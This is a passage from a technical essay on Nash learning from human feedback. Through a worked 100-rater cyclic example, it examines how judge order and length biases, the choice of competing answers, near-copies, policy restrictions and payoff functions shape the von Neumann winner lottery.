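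*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* instead adds an ordinary reward to the General Preference Model, so the score has a ranked part and a cyclic part. In theory, the split is unique if the cyclic part averages to zero. For the 100 raters, the ranked part puts B first, A second and C third, as a reward model does. The cyclic part adds 0.48 to the log odds of each of A over B, B over C and C over A. In a trained model, the average was not zero, so the cyclic part probably also contained some of the ranking.

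The table gives each design's best average score, in per cent, on two benchmarks of human-style preferences.

| Benchmark and base model | Scalar reward | General Preference Model | Ranked and cyclic parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B | 74.9 | 82.3 | – |
| RewardBench, Llama 3.1 8B | 90.6 | 91.9 | – |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma 2B | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| RewardBench 2, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 | 70.1 | 71.0 |

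The newer designs do better, though mostly by a point or two with the larger base model. These benchmarks test whether a model can tell better answers from worse ones. A ranking could do that perfectly, so the gains are not evidence that the raters' preferences contain cycles.

Zhang and colleagues' model predicted 100 per cent of the preferences in four cyclic datasets, compared with between 50 and 63 per cent for a scalar reward model. No ranking can get more than two thirds of a three-answer cycle right, so the best of the scalar model's scores were close to the maximum possible. But the researchers made the cycles themselves, using answers with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness and changing which quality decided each comparison until the preferences formed a loop. The experiment therefore shows that the model can store a cycle, but it doesn't show whether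 the model can recover one from the disagreements of real raters.

### What the judge can tell apart

A judge can also lose a cycle in the raters' preferences by treating different answers as the same. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study reward models that score an answer from a limited set of features. They prove that the loss above the theoretical minimum splits exactly into the information lost when the features merge answers that raters distinguish, and the misfit that remains because no single set of rewards can match the preferences still visible through those features.

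Their example has three answers in a cycle, each beating the next by two to one. With only one feature, the model cannot distinguish the first and third answers. The second beats one of them and loses to the other by the same margin, so every comparison becomes a tie and the cycle disappears. Adding a second feature that separates the answers restores the cycle. Richer features reduce the first kind of loss but can increase the second. In experiments with ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

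A preference model that can represent cycles avoids the second kind of loss but not the first. Suppose a model cannot tell A from C in the 100-rater example, and the two appear equally often in its training data. It will learn that B wins 55 per cent of the time against either, the average of 40 and 70, so the lottery gives B probability 1. If the model confuses B with C instead, the lottery gives A probability 1. If it confuses A with B, the lottery excludes C but leaves the split between A and B undetermined. A designer might defend any of these feature sets on cost or accuracy without knowing which answer they favour.

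### Order effects and length

Suppose a judge gives A 66 per cent against B when A comes first, and gives B 46 per cent when B comes first. The two figures should total 100 but total 112. Munos and colleagues assume in their theory that the figures always total 100, but Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use, including theirs, do not guarantee it. Without that guarantee, the lottery can include answers outside the Smith set.

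An extreme case follows from the proof by Shi and colleagues. Three answers form a cycle with majorities of 60 to 40, and each beats a fourth answer by 51 to 49. When the judge compares two answers in the cycle, it underrates whichever comes first, giving it 55 per cent instead of 60, or 35 instead of 40. Its comparisons with the fourth answer are accurate. If the developer always puts the proposer's answer first, the fourth answer gets probability 1, although every other answer beats it. Against an equal mixture of the three, the fourth answer scores 49 per cent on average, while each of the three scores only 46.7.

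Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results restores the balance. In the first example, A gets (66 + 54) / 2 = 60 per cent, the correct share. But *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that averaging also weakens real preferences. It estimates that one Gemma judge simply picked whichever answer came first in about 88 per cent of its choices, and averaging turns those choices into ties.

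This matters for the lottery because order effects are strongest on close pairs. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six language models compare school texts by difficulty, with each pair shown in both orders. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict both times on 96 per cent of the pairs that people rated furthest apart, but on only 66 per cent of the closest. Suppose a judge of the 100 raters' answers chooses by position in half of its comparisons between C and A, in a quarter of those between A and B, and never between B and C. After averaging, the margins for these pairs change from 10, 20 and 40 points to 5, 15 and 40. Every majority is still correct, but B's probability falls from 0.14 to 0.08 and A's rises from 0.57 to 0.67.

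Order effects vary widely between judges:

- *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that verdicts failed to reverse with the order on 25 per cent of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76 per cent for Llama 3 8B.
- In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges of answers containing advertisements averaged 31 per cent.
- On one set of long answers, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) measured 56 per cent for GPT-5.2.
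- *BayesJudge* (2026) found almost no order effect in DeepSeek-V4-Flash but a strong pull towards the second answer in Claude Haiku 4.5.

These are mostly general-purpose models with a prompt, and a judge trained on human labels in shuffled order may do better.

Averaging over the two orders doesn't remove a bias towards long answers, whether in a judge or a rater. When Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with their two-billion-parameter preference model, its answers grew 32 per cent longer, against 10 per cent for a policy trained with a scalar reward. The first policy won 48 per cent of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo and the second won 44 per cent, but after an adjustment for length the figures were 38 and 42 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the preference model may have good reason to favour fuller answers.

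Suppose B is the longest of the three answers the 100 raters compared, and the judge adds eight points to B's share in every comparison. A's lead over B shrinks to 52–48, and B's lead over C grows to 78–22. The lottery becomes 0.80 A, 0.14 B and 0.06 C, so the bias towards B raises only A's probability. If the bonus is above ten points, B beats both A and C and gets probability 1.

### Cycles in language-model judges

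In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often a judge's verdicts on three models' answers to the same instruction fit no ranking, averaging over both orders of presenting each pair of answers. For GPT-4 Turbo the rate was 4 per cent when the models differed clearly in quality and 8 per cent when they were similar. For GPT-3.5 Turbo it was between 21 and 23 per cent in every case. Deciding the three comparisons by coin toss would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's cycles look much like guesswork. When Xu and colleagues pooled all the instructions to compare 20 models overall, GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts contained no cycles.

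Brocai and Becker found fewer still. Across two collections of texts, none of their six judges produced a measurable rate of strict cycles, in which each text beats the next and the last beats the first. Nearly all the inconsistencies involved ties, which the researchers recorded whenever a judge's verdict changed with the order of the texts. A judge might fail to separate A from B or B from C but still prefer A to C. That breaks the strict rules of a ranking, but it is expected of a judge that cannot detect small differences. The judges also applied a single criterion, such as which text is easier to read, which left little room for the conflicts of values that can produce cycles in raters' preferences.

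The developer's settings also affect the rate of intransitivity. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found more intransitivity in pairwise ranking when judges wrote out their reasoning first, even though this made them more accurate. Averaging over a judge's possible verdicts, instead of taking the most likely one, reduced intransitivity.

Some developers remove cycles on purpose. *ELSPR* (2025) treats them as faults in the data used to train judges and proposes a way to remove them. Removing them makes sense if the judge should apply one standard consistently, but if the cycles come from pooled disagreement between people, it discards preferences that NLHF is supposed to respect.

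The training schedule in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* removes cycles less visibly. In round t, it multiplies the ranked part of the score by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t, so the cyclic part has no weight in the first round. Both multipliers approach 1 only over many rounds, but the main reported results come from the third, when the cyclic part has 42 per cent of its full weight. For the 100 raters, B would win the first round's game outright, A would win the next several, and the cycle would not reappear until round 15.

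### The summarisation experiment

NLHF's 59.8 per cent win rate against RLHF in writing summaries also depends on a machine judge. Munos and colleagues started from a model that summarises online posts, trained one copy by RLHF and 12 others by variants of NLHF, and had a much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, compare the results. The winning variant trained against a blend of itself and the starting model, weighted mostly towards itself.

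It was the best of the 12. Only one other beat the RLHF model by more than the 2.3-point margin of error, and seven lost to the RLHF model. Munos and colleagues say they have not proved superiority. They say a fair comparison is difficult because one method learns from a preference model and the other from a reward model, and the quality of those models also affects the outcome.

The win rates depended heavily on how they were measured. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the best variant had a win rate of 59.8 per cent against the RLHF model, and pure self-play had 49 per cent. The rates rose to 76.9 and 74 per cent on a measure that combined the preference model used in training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. An unknown part of each increase comes from the penalty rather than from disagreement between the judges.

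PaLM 2's verdicts contain a cycle. The RLHF model beat the self-play model with 51.1 per cent, the self-play model beat a variant that averages past versions of itself with 51.2 per cent, and that variant beat the RLHF model with 51.0 per cent. All three leads are well within the margin of error, so the cycle may be due to sampling error.

### Telling a raters' cycle from a judge's error

Repeating a comparison with the answers in reverse order can expose some of the judge's errors, and so can using a second judge. These checks are not enough, because both judges may share a bias towards length or a familiar style. The direct test is to find triples of answers where the judge predicts a cycle and have people from the intended electorate compare all three pairs.

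The test needs many raters when majorities are narrow. Confirming a 55 per cent majority at the 5 per cent significance level, with a four-in-five chance of success, takes about 780 raters for that one pair, while a 70 per cent majority takes fewer than 50. A developer could not do this for every prompt, but could test a random sample of predicted cycles to estimate how many are real. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* treats transitivity as generally a sign of a better judge, especially when there is no curated dataset of cyclic human preferences. By that standard, a judge would score worse for correctly reproducing a cycle in the raters' preferences.

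*DIAL* (2026) takes a cheaper approach by estimating the order effects of several judges separately, then using a limited number of human comparisons to relate the corrected verdicts to people's preferences. Its results include the uncertainty from both steps. A developer could use such estimates to check whether a predicted cycle can be distinguished from a near-tie, but the estimates would still depend on who supplied the comparisons.

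### What correct majorities protect

Shi and colleagues prove that the game still gives a Condorcet winner probability 1 if the judge correctly predicts which answer the majority prefers in each pair and scores each answer as even with itself. The shares it predicts can otherwise be badly wrong. Only comparisons involving the winner matter, but there may be many of them. If a winner faces 99 rivals and the judge has an independent 97 per cent chance of getting each comparison right, its chance of getting them all right is only about 5 per cent. Real errors are not independent, however, and wide majorities are easier to predict than narrow ones.

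Correct majorities do not protect the proportions within a cycle. All four judges below get every majority among the 100 raters right, so they have the same accuracy:

| Predicted share for A over B, B over C, C over A | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 70, 55 (correct) | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 55, 55, 55 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 70, 60, 55 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
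| 65, 60, 75 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Errors of this kind can produce any lottery that gives all three answers some probability. A developer choosing between equally accurate judges may unknowingly be choosing between very different lotteries.

Close pairs can matter most when the target is a lottery. Brocai and Becker argue that developers should worry less about them, because mistakes there barely affect a ranking. C's lead over A is the narrowest of the three leads, at 55 to 45. If the judge reverses it, A becomes a Condorcet winner and the lottery picks A with probability 1. If the judge gets the direction right but predicts 60 to 40, B's probability rises from 0.14 to 0.25, even though B isn't in that comparison.

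## Which answers are allowed to compete

Even a judge that predicts every share correctly can compare only the answers it receives. The developer decides which answers it receives, for example by capping their length, filtering out refusals or banning certain claims. When preferences form a cycle, that decision can determine the whole result.

### Leaving one answer out

For the 100 raters, removing any one of the three answers breaks the cycle and leaves a simple majority vote between the other two:

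| Answers in the game | Von Neumann winner | Reward model's top answer |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 4/7 A, 1/7 B, 2/7 C | B |
| A and B | A | A |
| B and C | B | B |
| A and C | C | C |

Anyone who can exclude one answer can therefore pick the winner, by excluding whichever answer beats it. No rater has to change their mind.

A developer might drop C because it is a refusal and users came for help, drop A because it exceeds a length limit, or drop B because it names a drug dose that company policy forbids. None of these reasons depends on which answer benefits, yet each exclusion produces a different winner. If the length limit removes A, 60 raters get B although they prefer A. The choice of which answers to compare is therefore hidden and value-laden. Some exclusions are not hidden choices. For example, every reasonable designer would leave out instructions for making a nerve agent, however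 many raters liked them.

With two answers left, a reward model picks the same winner as the game, so going back to rankings would not remove this choice.

Excluding one answer can raise another's probability from 0 to 1. Dudík and colleagues give an example with five options in which the lottery gives three options equal probability and a fourth none. The fourth has the highest Borda score and beats every rival except one of those three, to which it loses 75 to 25. Without that option, the fourth would beat all the others and get probability 1.

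### Letting another answer in

A new answer changes the lottery only if it beats the current lottery on average. If the lottery beats the new answer, no answer can beat the lottery, so it remains the solution. For the same reason, removing an answer with zero probability changes nothing, as long as the solution is unique. Under the Borda count, adding or removing an answer that cannot win can still change the winner, because that answer adds to the scores of the answers that beat it.

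Suppose the 100 raters also consider a fourth answer, D, which 55 prefer to A, 30 prefer to B and 45 prefer to C. D wins 48.6 per cent of the time against the existing lottery, so the lottery does not change. If 60 raters prefer D to A instead of 55, D wins 51.4 per cent of the time, and the lottery becomes 1/2 A, 1/4 B and 1/4 D.

Adding D cuts C's probability in the lottery from 2/7 to zero, although 55 raters prefer C to D. C was in the lottery because it beats A. D beats A by a larger margin and does as well as C against B, so it replaces C. D also has the lowest Borda score of the four answers, and a reward model trained on evenly spread comparisons would rank B first with or without it. Here the lottery is more sensitive to adding D than the reward model is.

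Larger comparison sets are more likely to produce such mixtures. Dudík and colleagues drew random subsets from 136 ways of ranking search results and simulated how users would choose between them. The chance that a subset contained a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the subset grew. Even so, across more than one million sampled preference matrices, no von Neumann winner mixed more than five options, and most used one or three. If answers to ordinary prompts behave similarly, a developer could remove most of them without changing the result, but removing one of the few in the mixture could change it completely.

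### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Arrow's independence condition, also called independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that the collective choice between two options depend only on how people rank those two. Maura-Rivero and colleagues list it among the properties an alignment method should have where possible, and conclude from an experiment that maximal lotteries satisfy it.

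The researchers used their group of five people, three of whom like blue best. They first offered the model only red and blue, then added green. The copy trained with a reward model switched from blue to red when green was added, while the copy trained by self-play answered blue almost every time in both runs.

This shows a fault in the reward-based method, but it doesn't test what happens when preferences form a cycle. Blue is the Condorcet winner in both runs, so any method that always selects a Condorcet winner would choose it both times.

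Maura-Rivero and colleagues ran an experiment on an even cycle of three colours but did not remove a colour. In theory, each colour has a probability of one third, and removing any one would let a two-to-one majority raise one of the remaining colours to certainty and cut the other to zero, even though nobody had changed how they rank those two. In the 100-rater example, A is four times as likely as B when C competes, but removing C leaves B with no chance.

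In their theoretical discussion, they claim only that the lottery has the property "in a probabilistic sense". They take this version from a 2020 paper by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt, which considers people's preferences between lotteries. It requires that if two lotteries use only certain options, such as A and B, society's preference between them depends only on how individuals compare lotteries over those options.

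Among the 100 raters, always giving A beats tossing a coin between A and B 55 per cent of the time, and C has no effect on that figure. But the axiom covers only that comparison. It does not require the best lottery to stay the same, or to keep A and B in the same proportion, when lotteries that include C can also compete. So C can change how often the model gives A or B, even though it cannot change the majority between them.

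*RLHF and IIA* (2023), a paper that Maura-Rivero and colleagues discuss, uses yet another definition of independence, inspired by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, and finds that RLHF does satisfy it. Luce's condition requires the ratio between two options' probabilities to stay the same whatever else is available. That can be a fault. Suppose a model says "cat" and "dog" half the time each. If "feline" is added with the same score, each word gets one third, so "dog" loses probability only because "cat" has a synonym.

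### Exact copies

Adding an exact synonym of one answer doesn't change the probabilities the von Neumann winner assigns to the others. If the comparison set contains A and a copy that performs identically against every rival, the lottery still gives B 1/7 and C 2/7, and A and its copy share the remaining 4/7. Khalaf and colleagues list this among the standard properties of the lottery. It holds because a challenger does equally well against A and its copy, so moving probability between them gives no rival an advantage.

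This improves on the reward model, which switched its top answer from B to A when a copy of A was added to the sample. Dudík and colleagues consider this protection especially important for learning systems, because a large set of possible policies may contain many that behave identically.

Khalaf and colleagues extend the guarantee to inferior copies, such as an older, weaker version of a model. If the copy does no better than the original against any opponent, adding it leaves every other option's probability unchanged. Their proof covers both their robust lotteries and the ordinary von Neumann winner.

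### Near-copies

Adding a near-copy of an answer can greatly change the probabilities if the copy does slightly better than the original. Suppose x beats y by 50.5 to 49.5. As the Condorcet winner, x gets probability 1. Now add y′, a light rewording of y, which beats x by 50.5 to 49.5 and loses to y by the same score. The three answers form a cycle with equal margins, so the probability of x falls from 1 to 1/3, and y and y′ get 1/3 each.

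Making the copy closer does not solve the problem, because the lottery depends only on the ratios between the margins. It would be the same if each majority were 50.005 to 49.995. Halpern and colleagues warn that approximate copies can change the lottery no matter how precise they are.

The probability of x depends largely on the margin by which raters prefer y to y′, even though y and y′ are two wordings of the same answer and x has different content. If 55 per cent of raters preferred y to y′, x would get 0.83, but if only 50.05 per cent did, it would get 0.05.

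Near-copies do less damage when majorities are clear. If x beat y by 60 to 40, a rewording of y that did one point better against x would still lose, and x would keep probability 1. In the 100-rater cycle, suppose a paraphrase of A ties with A and does equally well against C, but gets 61 per cent against B instead of 60. The paraphrase then gets a probability of 0.556 and A gets zero, while B gets 0.139 and C 0.306. These are all within two percentage points of the original probabilities, with the paraphrase in A's place. Near-copies therefore do the most damage when the leading answers are almost tied, as several good answers to an open-ended question may well be.

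### Deciding what counts as similar

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, study the same problem for reward models. They call a method robust if a sufficiently close copy of an answer receives nearly the same reward as the original and leaves all other rewards nearly unchanged. They prove that standard reward fitting fails this test. Their repair weights each answer by its share of the space of possible answers, and they prove that it passes. The proof assumes that similar answers have similar value to each rater.

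In one of their examples, three answers sit at corners of a square and have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of one of the heavier answers raises the combined weight of the two only from 0.375 to 0.42, but the near-copy takes most of that weight and leaves the original with 0.025.

Procaccia and colleagues also tested the method on the prompt "Describe Paris". They used a language model to write the descriptions and separate language-model calls to simulate three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. On the original data, the standard reward model scored descriptions of romance highest. When the researchers added near-copies, it scored art highest. The weighted model's average scores for the three topics barely changed. The researchers constructed the case to show that copies can matter, and they draw no conclusion about how often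 they do in practice.

The experiment measured similarity as the distance between numerical representations produced by an OpenAI model, and the researchers also had to define the space of all possible answers. They acknowledge that other weighting schemes would work too. Halpern and colleagues note that the repair replaces the task of finding duplicates with that of specifying which answers count as close. For example, a pharmacist may see two answers that recommend the same medicine in different tones as near-copies, while a frightened patient may not.

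The weights do not carry over directly to the game, because its solution does not depend on how often an answer appears. A developer could instead merge similar answers into groups and let the groups compete. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping for reward models, partly because it gives each alternative more comparisons. But grouping can make the game's solution depend on how often each answer is sampled. In the example with x, y and y′, suppose the developer merges y and y′ and averages their results against x. If the two wordings are equally common, the group ties with x. If y supplies three quarters of the group's samples, x wins and gets probability 1, and if y′ supplies three quarters, x gets probability 0.

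### Rivals that the model writes itself

Nobody can list every possible answer to an ordinary prompt, so during training the competing answers come from the current model, its past versions, or a blend of the current and starting models.

An answer can compete only if at least one of these policies produces it, and a rare answer seldom competes. If a model gives C once in 100 answers and training compares answers in batches of eight, only about 8 per cent of the batches will include C. In the other batches, A and B compete without it. C can become more common over many rounds because it beats A when the two are compared, but a developer who stops training early may release a model that has learned mostly from comparisons between A and B.

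In the colour experiments, Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose by hand which answers could compete. When the training data included only one answer in a pair, their scoring rule made that answer always win. "Purple" would therefore have lost every comparison with red, blue or green, although no simulated voter had judged it. The rule is sensible when the prompt lists the permitted colours, but on an open question it would penalise an answer merely because nobody had collected comparisons for it.

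### When whole policies compete

The competitors can also be policies instead of single answers. Dudík and colleagues start with a class of policies, each giving one answer in every context, such as a search query. They score one policy against another by its average margin across contexts, weighted by how often each context occurs. The von Neumann winner is a lottery over policies that no policy in the class beats on average.

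If the class of allowed policies contains every possible policy, the prompts do not interact. Munos and colleagues show that their training procedure then works on each prompt separately, so how often a prompt occurs does not affect its solution, as long as it sometimes occurs. If the class is restricted, a policy can make up for losing on one prompt by winning on another.

Suppose that a model must be either blunt on all prompts or cautious on all prompts. On requests for editing advice, 60 per cent of raters prefer the blunt answer. On questions about grief, 80 per cent prefer the cautious one. If 70 per cent of prompts concern editing, the cautious policy wins 52 per cent of comparisons. If 80 per cent do, the blunt policy wins 52 per cent. In each case the winner gets probability 1. A model that could vary its style by prompt would be blunt about editing and cautious about grief in both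 cases. With the 70–30 mix, it would beat the cautious policy by 57 to 43, but it cannot compete if the class of allowed policies excludes it.

Restricted classes can also produce cycles when the raters agree completely. For example, there might be three models and three equally common kinds of prompt, with every rater ranking the models 1, 2, 3 on mathematics, 2, 3, 1 on poetry and 3, 1, 2 on law. Averaged over prompts, model 1 beats model 2, model 2 beats model 3 and model 3 beats model 1, each by two thirds to one third, so the lottery gives each model a probability of one third. If more than half the prompts were about mathematics, model 1 would get probability 1. A system that sent each prompt to the best model for it would satisfy every rater.

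Comparisons between entire released models are a strong form of this restriction. On LMArena, the ordinary lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, which left performance gaps for some prompt languages. Khalaf and colleagues also found that non-English groups substantially preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash to Claude Opus 4 Thinking, although the Claude model was stronger overall. The problem is milder for a single language model, which can adapt its answers to the prompt. But the same parameters produce all its answers, and training that improves one kind can worsen another. When this happens, the developer's mix of training prompts helps determine whose questions get the better answers.

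### Whether preference models depend on the data distribution

Munos and colleagues describe a preference model as "essentially invariant" to the distribution of its training data. Their reason is that the share of people who prefer one answer to another does not depend on how often the pair appears in the data.

This is correct with unlimited data and a model that can represent every share. Changing how often A, B and C appear can put any of them at the top of a reward model's ranking, but it would not change a perfect preference model, and therefore would not change the lottery.

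The argument covers only pairs that appear in the data. If raters compare A with B and B with C, but never A with C, even unlimited data on the first two pairs leave the share who prefer A to C unknown. A preference model that extrapolated as the Bradley–Terry formula does would predict that 78 per cent prefer A to C. The lottery would then give A probability 1, although 55 of the 100 raters prefer C to A.

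Munos and colleagues write that, with limited data or an imperfect model, a preference model's predictions may still depend on the data distribution, because their quality depends on how much data the developer has collected for similar comparisons. They expect this dependence to be much weaker than a reward model's, but they do not measure the difference.

Small samples are most likely to get close majorities wrong. Although 55 per cent of the raters prefer C to A, a developer who estimates each pair separately and collects 20 independent judgements of A against C will find a majority for A about a quarter of the time. With 500 judgements, this falls to about 1 per cent. The mistake would give A probability 1, so how the developer divides the labelling budget among the pairs affects how likely the cycle is to appear in the estimated preferences.

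When a preference model cannot represent the difference between two answers, its results can depend on how often each was sampled, and more data will not remove that dependence. For example, if a model cannot tell A from C, and the two appear equally often in comparisons with B, it predicts a 55 per cent share for B against either, and B gets probability 1. If A appears nine times as often as C, B's predicted share falls to 43 per cent and B gets probability 0. The outcome changes when A supplies two thirds of the comparisons. In this case the preference model is as sensitive to sampling as a reward model, for much the same reason, because both average over differences they cannot represent.

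Munos and colleagues see a practical benefit in preference models when developers repeatedly collect data and retrain. Developers must relearn a reward model from scratch after each round, because the new policy produces a different mix of answers, but they can keep a preference model and add to it. However, each round also adds new answers to the game, and any new answer that beats the current lottery on average changes the target, even if the judge's predictions for the old pairs stay the same.

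## Whether the game counts majorities, margins or strength of feeling

Even with a fixed electorate, an accurate judge and an agreed list of answers, someone has to decide how many points a share of raters is worth. Munos and colleagues use the share itself, so an answer that 60 per cent of raters prefer earns 0.6 points. Shi and colleagues see no reason why the game must use this rule. They replace each share P(y, z) with Ψ(P(y, z)), where Ψ can be any function that turns shares into points, and solve

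max over π of min over π′ of Σ π(y) π′(z) Ψ(P(y, z)).

This freedom predates language models. Brandl and colleagues note that Fishburn's 1984 version of the lottery allowed any odd function of the margin, meaning any function that gives opposite margins opposite scores. Several later authors used only the sign of the margin, which gives the winner but not the size of the win.

### What the payoff must satisfy

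Shi and colleagues ask which payoffs preserve the lottery's main guarantees, assuming that no two answers tie. The game gives a Condorcet winner probability 1 whenever one exists if and only if

Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) for every t above ½, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for every t below ½.

A win must be worth at least as much as a tie, and a loss must be worth less than a tie. A proposer who always submits the Condorcet winner then never scores below a tie. If the proposer ever submits anything else, a challenger who replies with the Condorcet winner keeps the proposer's average score below that of a tie.

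The other two guarantees need more. For payoffs that are continuous at ½, a Condorcet-consistent game always mixes several answers when there is no Condorcet winner if and only if

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(½).

A win and the matching loss must together be worth at least two ties. For the lottery to stay inside the Smith set, they must be worth exactly two ties:

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½), with losses still worth less than ties.

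A designer could have a good reason to break this symmetry. She might think a bad answer does more harm than a good one does good, and so score each comparison by its margin but double the losses. Take again the three answers that form a 60–40 cycle and each beat a fourth by 51 to 49. Against an equal mixture of the three, each of them averages (0 + 20 − 40)/3, or about −6.7 points, while the fourth answer scores −4 and gets probability 1.

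Doubling the wins instead keeps the mixture but can give probability to answers outside the Smith set. If six answers form two such cycles, and every answer in the first cycle beats every answer in the second by 51 to 49, the lottery gives the second cycle a total probability of 24 per cent.

Horwitz and colleagues express caution in another way, using risk measures that give extra weight to bad outcomes. The designer sets the degree of caution. These measures change the solution, but they prove that for a broad class of risk measures the two players still end up with the same policy, so training still needs only one model.

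### Four payoffs for the 100 raters

Shi and colleagues regard the breadth of their conditions as a sign of robustness, because a developer can get the payoff quite wrong and still find the Condorcet winner. In a cycle, however, these broad conditions don't determine how much probability each answer gets. With a symmetric payoff, the rule for three-answer cycles still holds, but with points in place of margins, so each answer's probability is proportional to the points for the majority between the other two.

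| Points for a share t | A | B | C | Raters given their first choice, per cent | Raters given their last choice, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The share, t | 0.571 | 0.143 | 0.286 | 31 | 31 |
| Log odds, log(t / (1 − t)) | 0.583 | 0.138 | 0.279 | 31 | 31 |
| Cube, (t − ½)³ | 0.877 | 0.014 | 0.110 | 30 | 27 |
| Who won | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 33 | 33 |

The last two columns show averages over many draws. The first three payoffs meet the Smith condition. The "who won" payoff jumps at ½, so the theorem for continuous payoffs doesn't cover it. Shi and colleagues prove separately that this payoff also keeps the lottery inside the Smith set, and that the lottery is always mixed when there is no Condorcet winner.

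Using log odds instead of margins makes little difference here, because the two are almost proportional when shares lie between 30 and 70 per cent, though log odds grow much faster near unanimity. If the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the log odds equal the difference between the two options' rewards, and the game becomes ordinary reward maximisation. Shi and colleagues therefore describe the log-odds game as a natural extension of RLHF to preferences that no reward can represent.

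The cube exaggerates large majorities. B's 70 per cent against C is the largest in the cycle, so A, the answer outside that pair, gains most. The 30 raters who rank the answers A, B, C clearly do better under the cube than under plain shares, since their first choice becomes more likely and their last choice less likely. The 25 who rank B, C, A do worse for the opposite reasons. Counting only which answer wins each pair reverses both effects. For each of the other 45 raters, the effect of the cube is mixed because it makes both their first and last choices less likely.

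Payoffs not shown in the table can produce other splits. If a larger share never earns fewer points, A always gets at least as much probability as C, and C at least as much as B. Within that order, a symmetric payoff can give A anything from a third to almost 1. For example, a designer who treats 55–45 as almost a tie and counts any lead of 20 percentage points or more in full gives A and C almost half each and B almost nothing. The conditions of Shi and colleagues also allow a larger share to earn fewer points, which makes any split possible.

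### Asking one rater or asking them all

The best argument for plain shares is that the score is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers the proposer's answer. The other payoffs don't have this interpretation. Under the cube, the resulting lottery loses to C by 54 to 46 when a random rater judges each pair.

A designer could instead put each pair to a vote of all 100 raters and ask which lottery wins more of these votes. No lottery beats equal thirds on that test. Both tests treat the raters equally, and both produce a lottery that is unbeaten in a sense the raters could understand. They differ over whether C's 55 to 45 win over A should count as much as B's 70 to 30 win over C.

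In an intermediate case, three randomly chosen raters judge each pair and the majority decides. An answer preferred by a share t of raters then wins with probability 3t² − 2t³, which meets the Smith condition, and the lottery becomes 0.560 A, 0.148 B and 0.292 C. With panels of 101 raters, it becomes roughly 0.38, 0.26 and 0.36. Many projects reduce several judgements of each pair to a majority label before training. A preference model trained on such labels learns to predict the panel's verdicts, so the number of raters per pair, which a manager might choose purely for reasons of budget, also helps determine the payoff.

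If the game counts only who won, the lottery no longer depends on how accurately a judge estimates margins, provided the judge gets every majority right, or on whether the designer drops ties or splits them. However, the payoff treats a 51 per cent majority exactly like a 95 per cent one, so a small error about a close pair can reverse it completely. Ignoring margins also weakens the guarantee that the lottery's expected distance from the raters is at most three times that of the best answer. *The Metric Distortion of Randomized Social Choice Functions* (2024) shows that the factor rises to four for lotteries based only on who won.

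Setting the payoff is therefore a hidden choice. A designer can defend shares, majorities or panels without mentioning A, B or C, even though the decision moves probability between groups of raters. Training a reward model involves a similar choice between graded and majority labels, so returning to rankings would not avoid it.

### Why no payoff can match a target distribution

A designer might hope to use this freedom to make the lottery proportional, so that a 51–49 split among the raters produces a 51–49 split in the model's answers. When preferences fit the Bradley–Terry formula, a natural way to extend this to many answers is to give each one a probability proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward. Shi and colleagues call this preference matching.

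A payoff that respects Condorcet winners cannot produce a target that gives every answer a nonzero probability. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the answer with the highest reward beats all the others, so such a payoff gives it probability 1. Shi and colleagues prove that smooth payoffs that ignore Condorcet winners fail too. Their theorem requires one scoring rule to work for every such target, with the target as the game's only solution. When the players submit different answers, the score may depend only on the ratio of the answers' target probabilities, which under the Bradley–Terry formula is the odds that raters prefer one to the other. When both submit the same answer, the score must be a fixed constant.

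The proof uses the fact that if the target gives every answer some probability and is the only solution, it must score equally well against every reply. The scores must stay equal when a little probability shifts from one answer to another. Only scoring formulas from one family can meet this requirement, and every useful formula in that family contains n, the number of possible answers.

If the number of possible answers, n, is known, the game can be scored so that its solution matches a target distribution. A player gets n − 1 points when both players submit the same answer, and otherwise loses points equal to the odds against its answer in a comparison with the other player's. Suppose the target is 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and the proposer chooses its answers at those rates. If the other player replies with the first answer, the proposer scores 2 points half the time, −5/3 points 30 per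 cent of the time and −5/2 points 20 per cent of the time. These scores average zero, as do those against the other two replies. But nobody knows how many answers a language model could write to an ordinary prompt, and the number is enormous.

The theorem does not rule out payoffs that are continuous but not smooth, and it does not cover games with a pull towards a reference policy. It also gives little guidance on the right result in a cycle, because Shi and colleagues know of no agreed matching target for preferences that do not fit the Bradley–Terry formula. One could use the rewards fitted to the 100 raters, which would give B 38 per cent, A 35 and C 27. No symmetric payoff that rises with the share can produce that result, because all such payoffs give B the least.

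### Strength of feeling

All these payoffs are based on how many raters prefer one option to another. A rater who finds C intolerable adds as much to B's share against C as one who only slightly prefers B.

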